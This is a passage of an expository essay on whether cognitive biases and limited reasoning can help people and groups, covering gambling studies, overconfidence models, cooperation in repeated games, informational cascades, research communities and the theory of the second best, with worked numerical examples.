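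Maia and McClelland's result doesn't explain why the patients played badly, but Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation in 2005. Deck B has no loss until the ninth card, so the bad decks look better at first and players have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people. Their main difficulty may therefore be giving up an option that used to pay.

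### Better bets after brain damage

In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues, including Bechara and Damasio, found a game in which damage to emotional areas of the brain helped. Players had $20 and 20 rounds. In each round they could keep $1 or stake it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 or nothing. As *Taking gambles at face value* points out, staking the dollar was worth $1.25 on average. Someone who staked it every time would end with $25 on average and have only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20. Patients with this damage staked their money more often than healthy players and earned more, $25.70 on average against $22.80. Healthy players became more cautious after a loss, although one toss has no effect on the next.

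*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient called MJ, who had damage on both sides of the brain. On each trial of a betting game, players chose one of two colours and then bet on it. Each colour had either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning, and these chances changed from time to time. MJ won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy players, who averaged about £14. He bet high when he was likely to win, though he was not significantly better at picking winners. Healthy players tended to repeat their previous bet size even after switching colours, and MJ did this less.

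Yet MJ can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, and he has outbursts of temper that puzzle him afterwards. He is only one patient, but 16 others with damage on one side of the brain were also less biased in their bets, and they won no more than healthy players. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that patients with a form of dementia affecting the same region don't show the usual pattern in Allais's problem either. Their choices satisfy the independence axiom, which most people's choices violate, but the disease still impairs their judgement in daily life.

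Losing emotion is therefore different from losing bias. Emotions can distort a bet on a coin, but they also help humans learn what is good for them. Brain damage can remove the distortion along with the ability to settle on a dish. A perfectly rational agent would switch decks as soon as its evidence favoured another deck, and would choose from the menu without delay, so Elliot and MJ are poor examples of one. The axioms allow such an agent to have feelings and to care about them, but they require it to have preferences, and a human without emotions might have too few preferences to act on.

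### Confidence and weak will

Overconfidence might help people start difficult projects. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001) models someone deciding whether to make an effort now for a reward later. Let c be the cost of the effort, V the value of success and θ the probability of success. The person multiplies the reward by an ordinary discount factor δ because it comes later. When the time for effort arrives, they also multiply the reward by β, which is less than 1 if they give the present too much weight.

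- In advance, the person wants to make the effort if θ > c / (δV).
- When the time comes, they make it only if θ > c / (βδV).

Suppose a student is considering entering an essay competition. The effort has a disutility of 30, winning has a utility of 100, δ is 1 and β is 0.6. She therefore plans to write the essay if she thinks her chance of winning is above 0.3, but when the time comes, she writes it only if she thinks her chance is above 0.5.

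If her chance of success is 0.4, writing the essay is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 when she considers it in advance. On the day, she gives the later reward only 0.6 of its weight, so writing seems worth 0.6 × 40 − 30 = −6 and she puts it off. If she wrongly believes her chance is 0.55, writing seems worth 0.6 × 55 − 30 = 3, so she writes the essay, as she had wanted to. But if her real chance is only 0.2, she would still write the essay if she believed it was 0.55, even though writing it is worth 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10.

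For someone whose β is 1, the two thresholds are the same, so overconfidence can only lead them to make efforts that aren't worthwhile. A weak-willed student has remedies other than overconfidence. She could promise a friend a forfeit worth 10 if she doesn't write the essay. Writing it would then seem better than the forfeit (−6 compared with −10), and she could keep an accurate view of her chances.

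The model also implies that weak-willed people may be better off avoiding information. I. J. Good showed that an agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence, but here the later self will use the evidence against the earlier self's wishes. Suppose the student's chance is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. If she doesn't find out which, she acts on the average of 0.55 and writes the essay, which is worth (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 by her earlier judgement. If she does find out, she gives up when her chance is 0.4, so she gains 40 only half the time, or 20 on average. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people sometimes drink before a test or prepare badly for it, since they then learn little about their ability from a poor result.

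In that case, the student is ignorant but not overconfident. Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who make themselves more likely to forget bad news, for instance by dwelling on praise. Someone who knows they do this has reason to distrust their good memories. Suppose the student gets bad news half the time, and her chance is 0.35 when she does and 0.6 when she doesn't. If she remembers everything, she writes the essay when her chance is 0.6. If she always forgets bad news and knows it, she can't tell which situation she is in, so she has to go by the average, 0.475. That is below the 0.5 she needs, so she never writes it.

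The model shows how overconfidence could help, but not how often it does. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1995 review by Mark Leary and Deborah Downs, which found that people with high self-esteem persevere more after failure but may also keep working on problems that can't be solved. They doubt that evolution built optimism into everyone, since many people are underconfident.

### Are accurate people sadder?

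In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people think too highly of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. They called these biases positive illusions and thought they help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

A correlation between flattering beliefs and happiness wouldn't show that the beliefs make people happy, because being happy may also lead people to think well of themselves. Also, some flattering beliefs are true. Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of themselves with what others said about them, and reported in 1995 that those who flattered themselves more tended to have poorer social skills and adjustment.

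Taylor and Brown drew support from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. Students could press a button or not, and a light came on or stayed off regardless. Mildly depressed students were better than the others at recognising that they had no control. The idea that depressed people see things more accurately became known as depressive realism.

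The other students may not have been wrong. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and there were long pauses between trials. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials with a press and 15 of 20 without one, so the button makes no difference. If a student also counts 40 pauses with no press and no light, the light came on in 75% of periods with a press but only 15 of 60, or 25%, without one. A student who reports some control may be using this extra evidence, though it is debatable whether they should, since they couldn't press the button during the pauses.

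*Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people may be more accurate because they are more passive. Someone who presses the button on almost every trial rarely sees what happens when they don't. If so, an active person could correct the error by pressing less often, without becoming sadder.

The effect is small at best. *Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Depressed people were also too positive on average, though less so than others. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested 246 online workers and 134 students with a similar button task and a test of overconfidence, and found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression were more accurate. Defenders of the original claim object that the 2022 study repeated only one of the four 1979 experiments, and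 that the effect appears only under certain conditions. Even so, an effect this small and uncertain gives little reason to fear that seeing oneself accurately causes depression.

### Learning more from good choices

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) found that a simple learner with a form of this bias can earn more reward than an unbiased one.

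Their learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. After each choice, it sees what both machines paid. It keeps an estimate V of each machine's average payment and changes it after each result R:

new V = V + α × (R − V)

Here α is the learning rate, which determines how far one result moves the estimate. An unbiased learner uses the same α for every result. A biased learner uses a higher α when the machine it chose does better than expected, or the other machine does worse, because these results confirm its choice. It uses a lower α for results that count against it.

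Suppose the rates are 0.3 and 0.05, and the learner values the chosen machine at 0.6. If the machine pays, the estimate rises to 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. If it doesn't, the estimate falls only to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.57. Over time, the learner overestimates the machine it usually chooses and underestimates the other. If the machines pay 60% and 40% of the time and the learner nearly always chooses the better one, its estimates settle around 0.9 and 0.1.

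This helps because the learner's choices are noisy. In the standard model, it chooses machine 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(V1 − V2) / T))

where T is the amount of noise. If T is 0.2, a learner with accurate estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 chooses the better machine 73% of the time. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. This example overstates the benefit, because a biased learner can also become attached to the wrong machine after some early luck. In simulations with 1,024 choices, Lefebvre and colleagues found that the best biased learner earned 1.6% more than one that simply averaged all past results when T was 0.1, and 5.5% more when T was 0.3. With no noise, the averaging learner did about 0.2% better.

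The bias still helped when the machines' payment probabilities changed during the game. It stopped helping in very short games, and when noise made every learner choose almost at random. The benefit also depends on seeing what both machines paid. Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer showed in 2013 that when a learner sees only the result of its own choice, optimism helps with some payment probabilities and pessimism with others.

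The bias compensates for noise in the learner's choices. Reducing T from 0.2 to 0.05 would produce the same choices as widening the gap between the estimates from 0.2 to 0.8, and it would keep the estimates accurate. A perfectly rational agent has no noise in its choices, so it would gain nothing from the bias. The biased learner's over-optimism also leads to bad choices. If it values a machine at 0.9 when the machine pays 0.6 on average, it will probably turn down a guaranteed payment of 0.75.

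Whether people learn this way is uncertain. Palminteri and colleagues reported the pattern in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), but Godara showed in *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) that their method can find a bias in a learner that has none. A Bayesian who begins with no idea how often a machine pays has a learning rate of 1/3 for the first result, 1/4 for the second and 1/5 for the third, because each new result matters less as evidence accumulates. Like a biased learner, this Bayesian becomes less likely to switch machines. A researcher who assumes that learning rates are constant will mistake this decline in switching for confirmation bias.

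Godara reanalysed the 2017 data and found that the Bayesian model described most participants best, after a penalty for models with more adjustable parameters. He doesn't conclude that people are Bayesian, because the result depends on the size of the penalty. He suggests testing what people believe about a machine by offering them a new one at the end. If a familiar machine pays half the time but a biased learner values it as if it paid 80% of the time, only the unbiased learner should prefer a new machine that pays 65% of the time.

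### Patterns in a few cases

Kareev's finding that small samples make strong correlations easier to notice suggests that a limited memory has a benefit. Suppose morning clouds and afternoon rain match on three days out of four, meaning that both occur or neither does. Someone who remembers five days has a 63% chance of seeing at least four matches. Someone who remembers 20 days has only a 41% chance of seeing at least 16, the same proportion. If both believe in a connection only when at least 80% of the days they remember match, the person with the shorter memory is more likely to discover it.

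A person who remembers fewer days also has more false alarms, seeing a link between clouds and rain where there is none. If clouds and rain matched only by chance, on half of all days, someone who remembered five days would still see at least four matches 19% of the time. Someone who remembered 20 days would see at least 16 matches only 0.6% of the time.

The person with the longer memory could do better on both counts by requiring only 13 matches out of 20. They would then detect the real connection 90% of the time and have false alarms 13% of the time. In 2005, Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson made a similar objection to Kareev, arguing that small samples lose their advantage once we count false alarms as well as successful detections. A perfectly rational agent would therefore lose nothing by remembering more. A small sample may still be good enough for a person who can't remember many cases,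 or who finds missing a connection much worse than imagining one.

### Irrational beliefs that bring knowledge

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti defends some irrational beliefs because they help people to know things. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), she calls such a belief "epistemically innocent" if it significantly benefits a person's knowledge or their ability to gain it, and they couldn't have got that benefit from a more rational belief available to them. For example, someone with dementia may have a distorted memory of their career that still preserves some true facts about who they are. If they can't recover an accurate memory, giving up the distorted one would leave them knowing less.

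People also invent reasons for their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. Bortolotti thinks such explanations can be useful even when they are false, because people who give reasons can discuss them with others and learn from the response.

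We would need evidence to know whether this benefit requires the false belief. A shopper who said "I'm not sure, perhaps it was the quality" might learn just as much from the discussion. Bortolotti's defence also depends on what a particular person can believe. The patient can't recover the memory, and the shopper doesn't know what caused the choice. An agent with a perfect memory and full knowledge of its own reasoning could form a more accurate belief in both cases.

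### What a perfect reasoner could still miss

Bénabou and Tirole mention two other benefits of self-confidence, which don't depend on weak will. One is that people may enjoy thinking well of themselves. A perfectly rational person who would love to believe they are a great pianist can't have that pleasure if they know they aren't, though they may enjoy other things more.

Overconfident people may also be better at convincing others. Suppose a job candidate has a 40% chance of doing the job well, and the interviewer hires anyone who seems at least 50% confident. If candidates can't hide what they think, one who is overconfident enough gets the job and a perfectly rational one doesn't. The advantage may not last, because an interviewer who learns that candidates are overconfident can demand more confidence.

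The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a starker example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that he no longer responds to threats and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug may well have the highest expected utility, so a perfectly rational agent could have good reason to take it, even though the agent would then stop being perfectly rational until it wore off.

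## What would groups lose if their members reasoned perfectly?

The father in Parfit's example gains from being irrational because the robber can see that threats no longer work on him. Cognitive limits and biases can also help people who have to cooperate, learn from each other's choices or divide research among themselves. In some models, groups of perfect reasoners do worse than groups whose members have poor memories, too much confidence or stubborn opinions. These results count less against perfect rationality if perfect reasoners could get the same benefits another way.

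### Defecting from the first round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. They score as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. Two players who care only about their own scores will therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

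The threat of later punishment might lead the two players to cooperate if they play repeatedly, but not if both know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round 10 neither can be punished later, so both defect. In round 9 each knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. The players end with 10 points each, while steady cooperation would have given them 30 each.

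This argument assumes that both players are perfectly rational, and it also assumes knowledge of each other's rationality. In round 9, each must know that the other is rational. In round 8, each must also know that the other knows this, and by round 1 the chain is nine steps long. A second argument doesn't need this chain. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But if there is any cooperation, a player who cooperates in the last round in which it occurs could gain by defecting instead. That player would lose nothing afterwards, because both players defect in all the later rounds anyway. So the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, contrasts this with experiments, in which real players sometimes cooperate.

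### Too little memory to count

Real players can't consider every strategy. Halpern puts the number of strategies in a game of n rounds at 2^(2^n − 1) in *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008). For ten rounds, that number has 308 digits. Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limiting players to simpler strategies can make cooperation stable.

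He modelled each player as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. For example, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Suppose two finite-state machines play tit-for-tat against each other for 100 rounds. They cooperate throughout and score 300 each. One of them could score 301 by defecting only in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate. Defecting any earlier would lose points overall. But to defect only in round 100, a machine has to count the rounds, and because the other player cooperates every time, counting requires a different state for each round. A machine with fewer than 100 states returns to an earlier state before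 the last round and keeps cooperating. So if both players have at least 2 states but fewer than 100, neither can improve on tit-for-tat.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents this simple case as Neyman's result, but his theorem also covers machines with enough states to count the rounds. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average score per round is within 1/k of the cooperative score of 3. For example, with k = 4 and 10,000 rounds, machines with between 10 and 10^16 states have an equilibrium in which they average at least 2.75, if 10,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply.

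Machines with 10^16 states could easily count to 10,000, so the players have to fill each other's memory. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed how to do this in a 1994 proof, which Yue and Mengrui outline in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*. Each player opens with a random series of moves, which serves as a "business card". After some rounds to even out the score, they cooperate for a while, show that they still remember both cards by playing back a combination of them, and then cooperate again. If either makes a mistake, the other defects for the rest of the game.

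A card of 20 moves can take 2^20 forms, or about a million, and a machine needs separate states for each card it might have to remember. It could free some states for counting rounds by forgetting some cards, but it would then lose far more whenever it met one of those cards than it could gain by defecting in the last round.

Halpern also reports the limits that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found. If both machines in a game of n rounds have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. But if at least one machine has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = ε / (12(1 + ε)), and the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε. For an average above 2.9, ε is 0.1 and c is about 0.0076. If 10,000 rounds is long enough, one machine could then have as many as 6 × 10^22 states and the other could have more. So only one player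 needs a limit on memory, and that limit can be very loose.

These theorems show that limited players can cooperate, but not that they will. A machine that always defects needs only one state, and always defecting is still the best reply to itself. The limits apply only to the machines, while the players who choose the machines maximise their scores as strictly as before. Russell and Subramanian therefore regard Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

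A small memory is a handicap in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Neyman shows that in matching pennies, a player whose opponent has an exponentially larger machine can lose almost every round.

### A small doubt about the other player

Cooperation can also arise when only one player has a reason not to count the rounds. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a game in which only one player loses points for using memory, and loses more than counting the rounds would gain. That player plays tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over ten rounds they would score 27 and 31 respectively before the deduction for memory, far more than the 10 each that backward induction gives.

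Merely suspecting that the other player is limited can be enough to make rational players cooperate. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies rational players who are not quite certain about each other. Suppose you are about to play 100 rounds and think there is a 1% chance that your opponent plays tit-for-tat and a 99% chance that they always defect.

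- If you always defect, you score 103 against tit-for-tat (4 points once, then 1 point 99 times) and 100 against a defector.
- If you cooperate until the other player defects, you score 300 against tit-for-tat and 99 against a defector.

Starting with cooperation has a 1% chance of gaining you 197 points and a 99% chance of losing you 1 point, so on average you gain about 1 point.

A rational opponent who understands this has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. As long as they do, you can't rule out that they really play that way, so you keep cooperating. Their first unprovoked defection would give them away, and you would both defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game, so in a long game the players cooperate most of the time. Andreoni and Miller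 tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted people's play well.

Doubt about other things can have the same effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, consider games in which the same outcome is best for both players. Two friends who both prefer the better of two cafés can still get stuck meeting at the worse one, because neither gains by switching alone. Suppose they play many times, and each thinks there is a small chance that the other follows some fixed strategy with a short memory. Then there are equilibria in which neither chooses at random, and all of these give both players nearly the best possible result.

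None of these players reasons badly. Cooperation fails in the original game because the players are certain about each other and about when the game will end. A perfectly rational agent need not have that certainty.

### Copying the crowd

People also learn from each other's choices. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a group can settle on the wrong option even when everyone in it reasons correctly.

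Suppose one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one. People choose between them one after another. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint agrees with her choice, he goes to the same restaurant. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. The probability that both choose A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if A is better, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if B is better. Now suppose they have both chosen A, and the third person's hint favours B. By Bayes' rule, her credence that A is better should be

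0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57

She is therefore right to ignore her hint and go to A. But she would also have gone to A if her hint had favoured it, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people may end up at A because of one or two hints, which Bikhchandani and his co-authors call an informational cascade.

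If the first two people choose different restaurants, their hints cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. A cascade eventually forms, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about one in four. If 21 people had shared their hints and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time.

Antonio Bernardo and Welch argued in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) that a few overconfident people can help such a group. They trust their own information too much to follow the crowd, so their choices reveal what they know. Suppose everyone knows that the third person always follows her own hint. She is right 70% of the time, but would be right 74% of the time if she reasoned correctly. If the first two people choose A and she chooses B, a fourth person whose hint favours B has good reason to choose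 B. Her overconfidence raises the fourth person's chance of being right from 74% to 78%. Later people do at least as well, since they can always copy the fourth person. Without her, nobody in the queue would do better than about 75%.

If everyone were overconfident, nobody would learn from anyone else and everyone would stay at 70%. In Bernardo and Welch's model, overconfident people also make more mistakes and die more often. The best proportion of overconfident people balances these losses against what others learn from them.

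Real people seem to have some of this bias. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined 13 experiments based on the cascade model and found that the average participant went against their own hint only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. The third person's hint in the restaurant example is only 1.3 times as likely to be wrong as right, so a typical participant would have followed it and revealed it to the others.

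### Stubborn researchers

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that confirmation bias can be useful in discussion. According to the argumentative theory they set out in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. If each person looks for arguments for their own view and criticises everyone else's, the group can examine every side without each member having to do so.

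They cite the Wason selection task as evidence. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 4. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about 10% of people working alone found the answer, compared with about 75% of groups.

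This is good evidence that people can recognise a sound argument, but weaker evidence that bias helps, because one member who sees the answer may simply explain it to the others. People can also argue for a side without believing in it, as lawyers do. Mercier and Sperber accept that discussion may only make a group more extreme when its members already agree.

Disagreement can also stop a group from giving up on a good idea too soon. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) discusses the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 found none. Most researchers dropped the idea until the 1980s, when new work showed that bacteria were a major cause.

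Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods with unknown success rates. In each round, every scientist uses the method they think is better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the better method does poorly by chance for a while, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. This happened more often when all the scientists saw each other's results than when each saw only a few colleagues' results.

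Stubborn initial opinions reduced the problem. Suppose doctors know that an old treatment cures half of patients, and 4 of the first 10 patients given a new treatment recover. Two scientists initially expected the new treatment to cure 60%. One held this opinion as firmly as if she had seen 3 cures in 5 patients. She now estimates (3 + 4) / (5 + 10), or 47%, so she goes back to the old treatment. The other held it as firmly as if he had seen 30 cures in 50. He now estimates (30 + 4) / (50 + 10), or 57%, so he continues with the new one.

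When the scientists were stubborn and saw few of each other's results, they did badly because too many of them stayed with the worse method for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when the problem is difficult, for example when the two methods are almost equally good.

Nathan Gabriel and O'Connor added confirmation bias to this kind of simulation in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). Their agents are more likely to ignore a result the less probable it seems to them. For example, someone who thinks a treatment cures 60% of patients would give 6 cures in 10 patients a probability of 25% and 3 cures a probability of 4%, so they would be more likely to ignore the second result. Moderately biased groups often found the better option more reliably than unbiased groups, because some members kept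 testing it after disappointing early results. In a stronger version, the agents always ignore results that seem too improbable. Groups could then split permanently into two camps that ignored each other's evidence, and they learned less well than unbiased groups.

In the previous section, bias made up for noise in the slot-machine learner's own choices, while in these simulations it makes up for the tendency of a whole group to follow the same early evidence. Simulations of such simple agents show how bias could help a research community, but not how often it does.

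Zollman's stubborn scientists also have coherent credences. They start with firm opinions and update them correctly. His groups go wrong because nobody uses the method that seems worse in order to learn more about it. A perfectly rational agent that cared about future results would try it whenever the information was worth the risk, as AIXI does.

### Promises, shared hints and agreed experiments

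One could reply that these examples show the limits of particular situations rather than of rationality. Two perfect reasoners facing a prisoner's dilemma would both gladly make defection impossible. If each left a deposit with a third party and lost 2 points of it for every defection, they would lose more by defecting than the 1 point they gain, so they would cooperate in all ten rounds. The people choosing a restaurant could share their hints. Scientists could agree to draw lots to decide who keeps testing the less promising method.

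Perfect reasoners would not need flaws such as overconfidence if they could do things like share their hints. Sharing hints works far better than relying on one overconfident person to reveal hers.

Perfect reasoners could also do well without such arrangements if they cared about each other. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma values the other's points as much as their own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting 4. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2, so both cooperate even in the last round. Someone who cared about the people behind her in the queue could also follow her own hint for their benefit, without overestimating how reliable it is.

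The reply is weaker when people are selfish and can't make binding agreements. In round 10, a selfish player has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate, so backward induction works as before. Sharing hints helps only if people are honest, and a diner who wants a quiet table has a reason to send others to the wrong restaurant. In research, each scientist may prefer to let others do the risky testing. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris showed in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) that rational agents who can see each other's results tend to experiment less than is best for the group. Competition for credit may partly correct this. Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that an ambitious scientist may do better with an unpopular approach, because fewer rivals are working on it.

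The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prosocial norms may be impossible in an idealised model yet common in several less idealised ones. Contracts, courts and research grants help imperfect people cooperate, and perfect reasoners could use them too. They would lose the most cooperation in dealings that no contract covers, such as a last favour between neighbours when one is about to move away.

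## Should limited reasoners try to come closer to the ideal?

Nobody can become a perfect reasoner, but people can get rid of some of their errors by learning Bayes' rule, looking for contradictions in their plans or taking a course on cognitive biases. The theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, gives a reason to doubt that having fewer errors will lead them to choose better. The best possible result usually depends on several conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when we can't meet one of them, we may do better by breaking some of the others that we could still meet.

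They had markets in mind. Suppose a factory with no competitors pollutes a river. It keeps its output low so that it can charge a high price, which also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would normally help consumers, but if nobody can stop the pollution, the extra output could leave the town worse off overall.

### Biases that offset each other

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a similar situation inside companies in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Managers tend to be too cautious because they judge each project on its own and give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion). They also tend to be too optimistic because they base forecasts on their plans and ignore how similar projects turned out.

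Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100, so its expected value is +50. A company that takes on many such projects should accept it. A manager who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, scores it 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5 and refuses. If the manager also overrates the chance of success at 0.6, the score is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 225 = +30, and the manager accepts. Correcting only the overestimate would therefore make this decision worse. A second project has the same possible gain and loss but a 0.3 chance of success, so its expected value is −10. The manager overrates this chance at 0.4, scores the project 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 225 = −55, and correctly refuses. If only the extra weight on losses were removed, the score would be 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = +20, and the manager would accept a project that loses money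 on average.

| Manager's biases | Project with a true chance of 0.5 | Project with a true chance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion and overconfidence | +30, accepts | −55, refuses |
| Loss aversion only | −12.5, refuses | −97.5, refuses |
| Overconfidence only | +80, accepts | +20, accepts |
| Neither | +50, accepts | −10, refuses |

With both biases, the manager makes the right decision each time. The manager turns down the good project if only the overconfidence is removed, and accepts the bad one if only the loss aversion is removed.

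The biases don't cancel completely. Projects like these are worth accepting when the true chance of success is above 1/3, but a manager who is loss-averse and overrates every chance by 0.1 accepts them only when it is above about 0.43. If true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this manager loses an average of 1.4 per project compared with perfect decisions. The average loss would be 1.5 with overconfidence alone and 5.8 with loss aversion alone. A course that only taught managers to forecast accurately would therefore more than quadruple the loss, while curing both biases would remove it.

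People who don't know how their biases interact can't do this calculation. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who lack the information to find the second-best policy should, under quite general conditions, follow the first-best rules wherever they can. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context. For someone trying to reason better, the disagreement matters most when two errors affect the same decision. Learning to add up a bill correctly is unlikely to upset a useful balance between biases, but learning to forecast accurately could, as with Bénabou and Tirole's student, whose overconfidence made up for her weak will.

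### What it means to come closer

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, points out that "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous. Suppose the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, but nobody turns up. Baking for 100 would copy a feature of the ideal party but waste the cake. It would make more sense to keep the ideal proportion of one slice per guest, which means baking nothing. The theory of the second best shows that keeping the remaining ideal proportions can also be a mistake.

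Daoust also distinguishes getting nearer to the ideal from getting more of what makes it valuable. For example, a hiker on the side of a small hill, with a valley between her and the highest mountain in the area, would first lose height if she walked towards the mountain. If a river in the valley stopped her from crossing, she would get higher by climbing the small hill instead.

The problem tends to arise when we can't improve one thing without considering the others. Daoust gives three signs of this. Two things may work only in combination, like a car and petrol. One may replace the other, like a second car when the first has broken down. Or they may interfere, like driving and drinking, each of which someone might enjoy separately. He finds the same dependence in science, where criticism from colleagues is less useful when everyone uses the same methods. A research agency that can't pay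 for a variety of methods may therefore have less reason to pay for more criticism.

### Some routes to coherence are better than others

For credences, the philosopher Julia Staffel makes closeness to the ideal more precise by measuring incoherence as the distance between an agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. In *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018), Glauber De Bona and Staffel asked whether agents who reduce this distance get part of two benefits of full coherence, greater accuracy and protection against Dutch books. They found that some ways of becoming less incoherent bring both.

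For someone who is 0.7 confident of rain and 0.5 confident of no rain, the nearest coherent credences, measured by the sum of squared differences, are 0.6 and 0.4. In the table below, inaccuracy is the squared-error score that Caie used, so lower is better. The certain loss is the amount a bookmaker is sure to win by selling this person two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, each priced at the person's credence in that outcome.

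| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it stays dry | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | $0.20 |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

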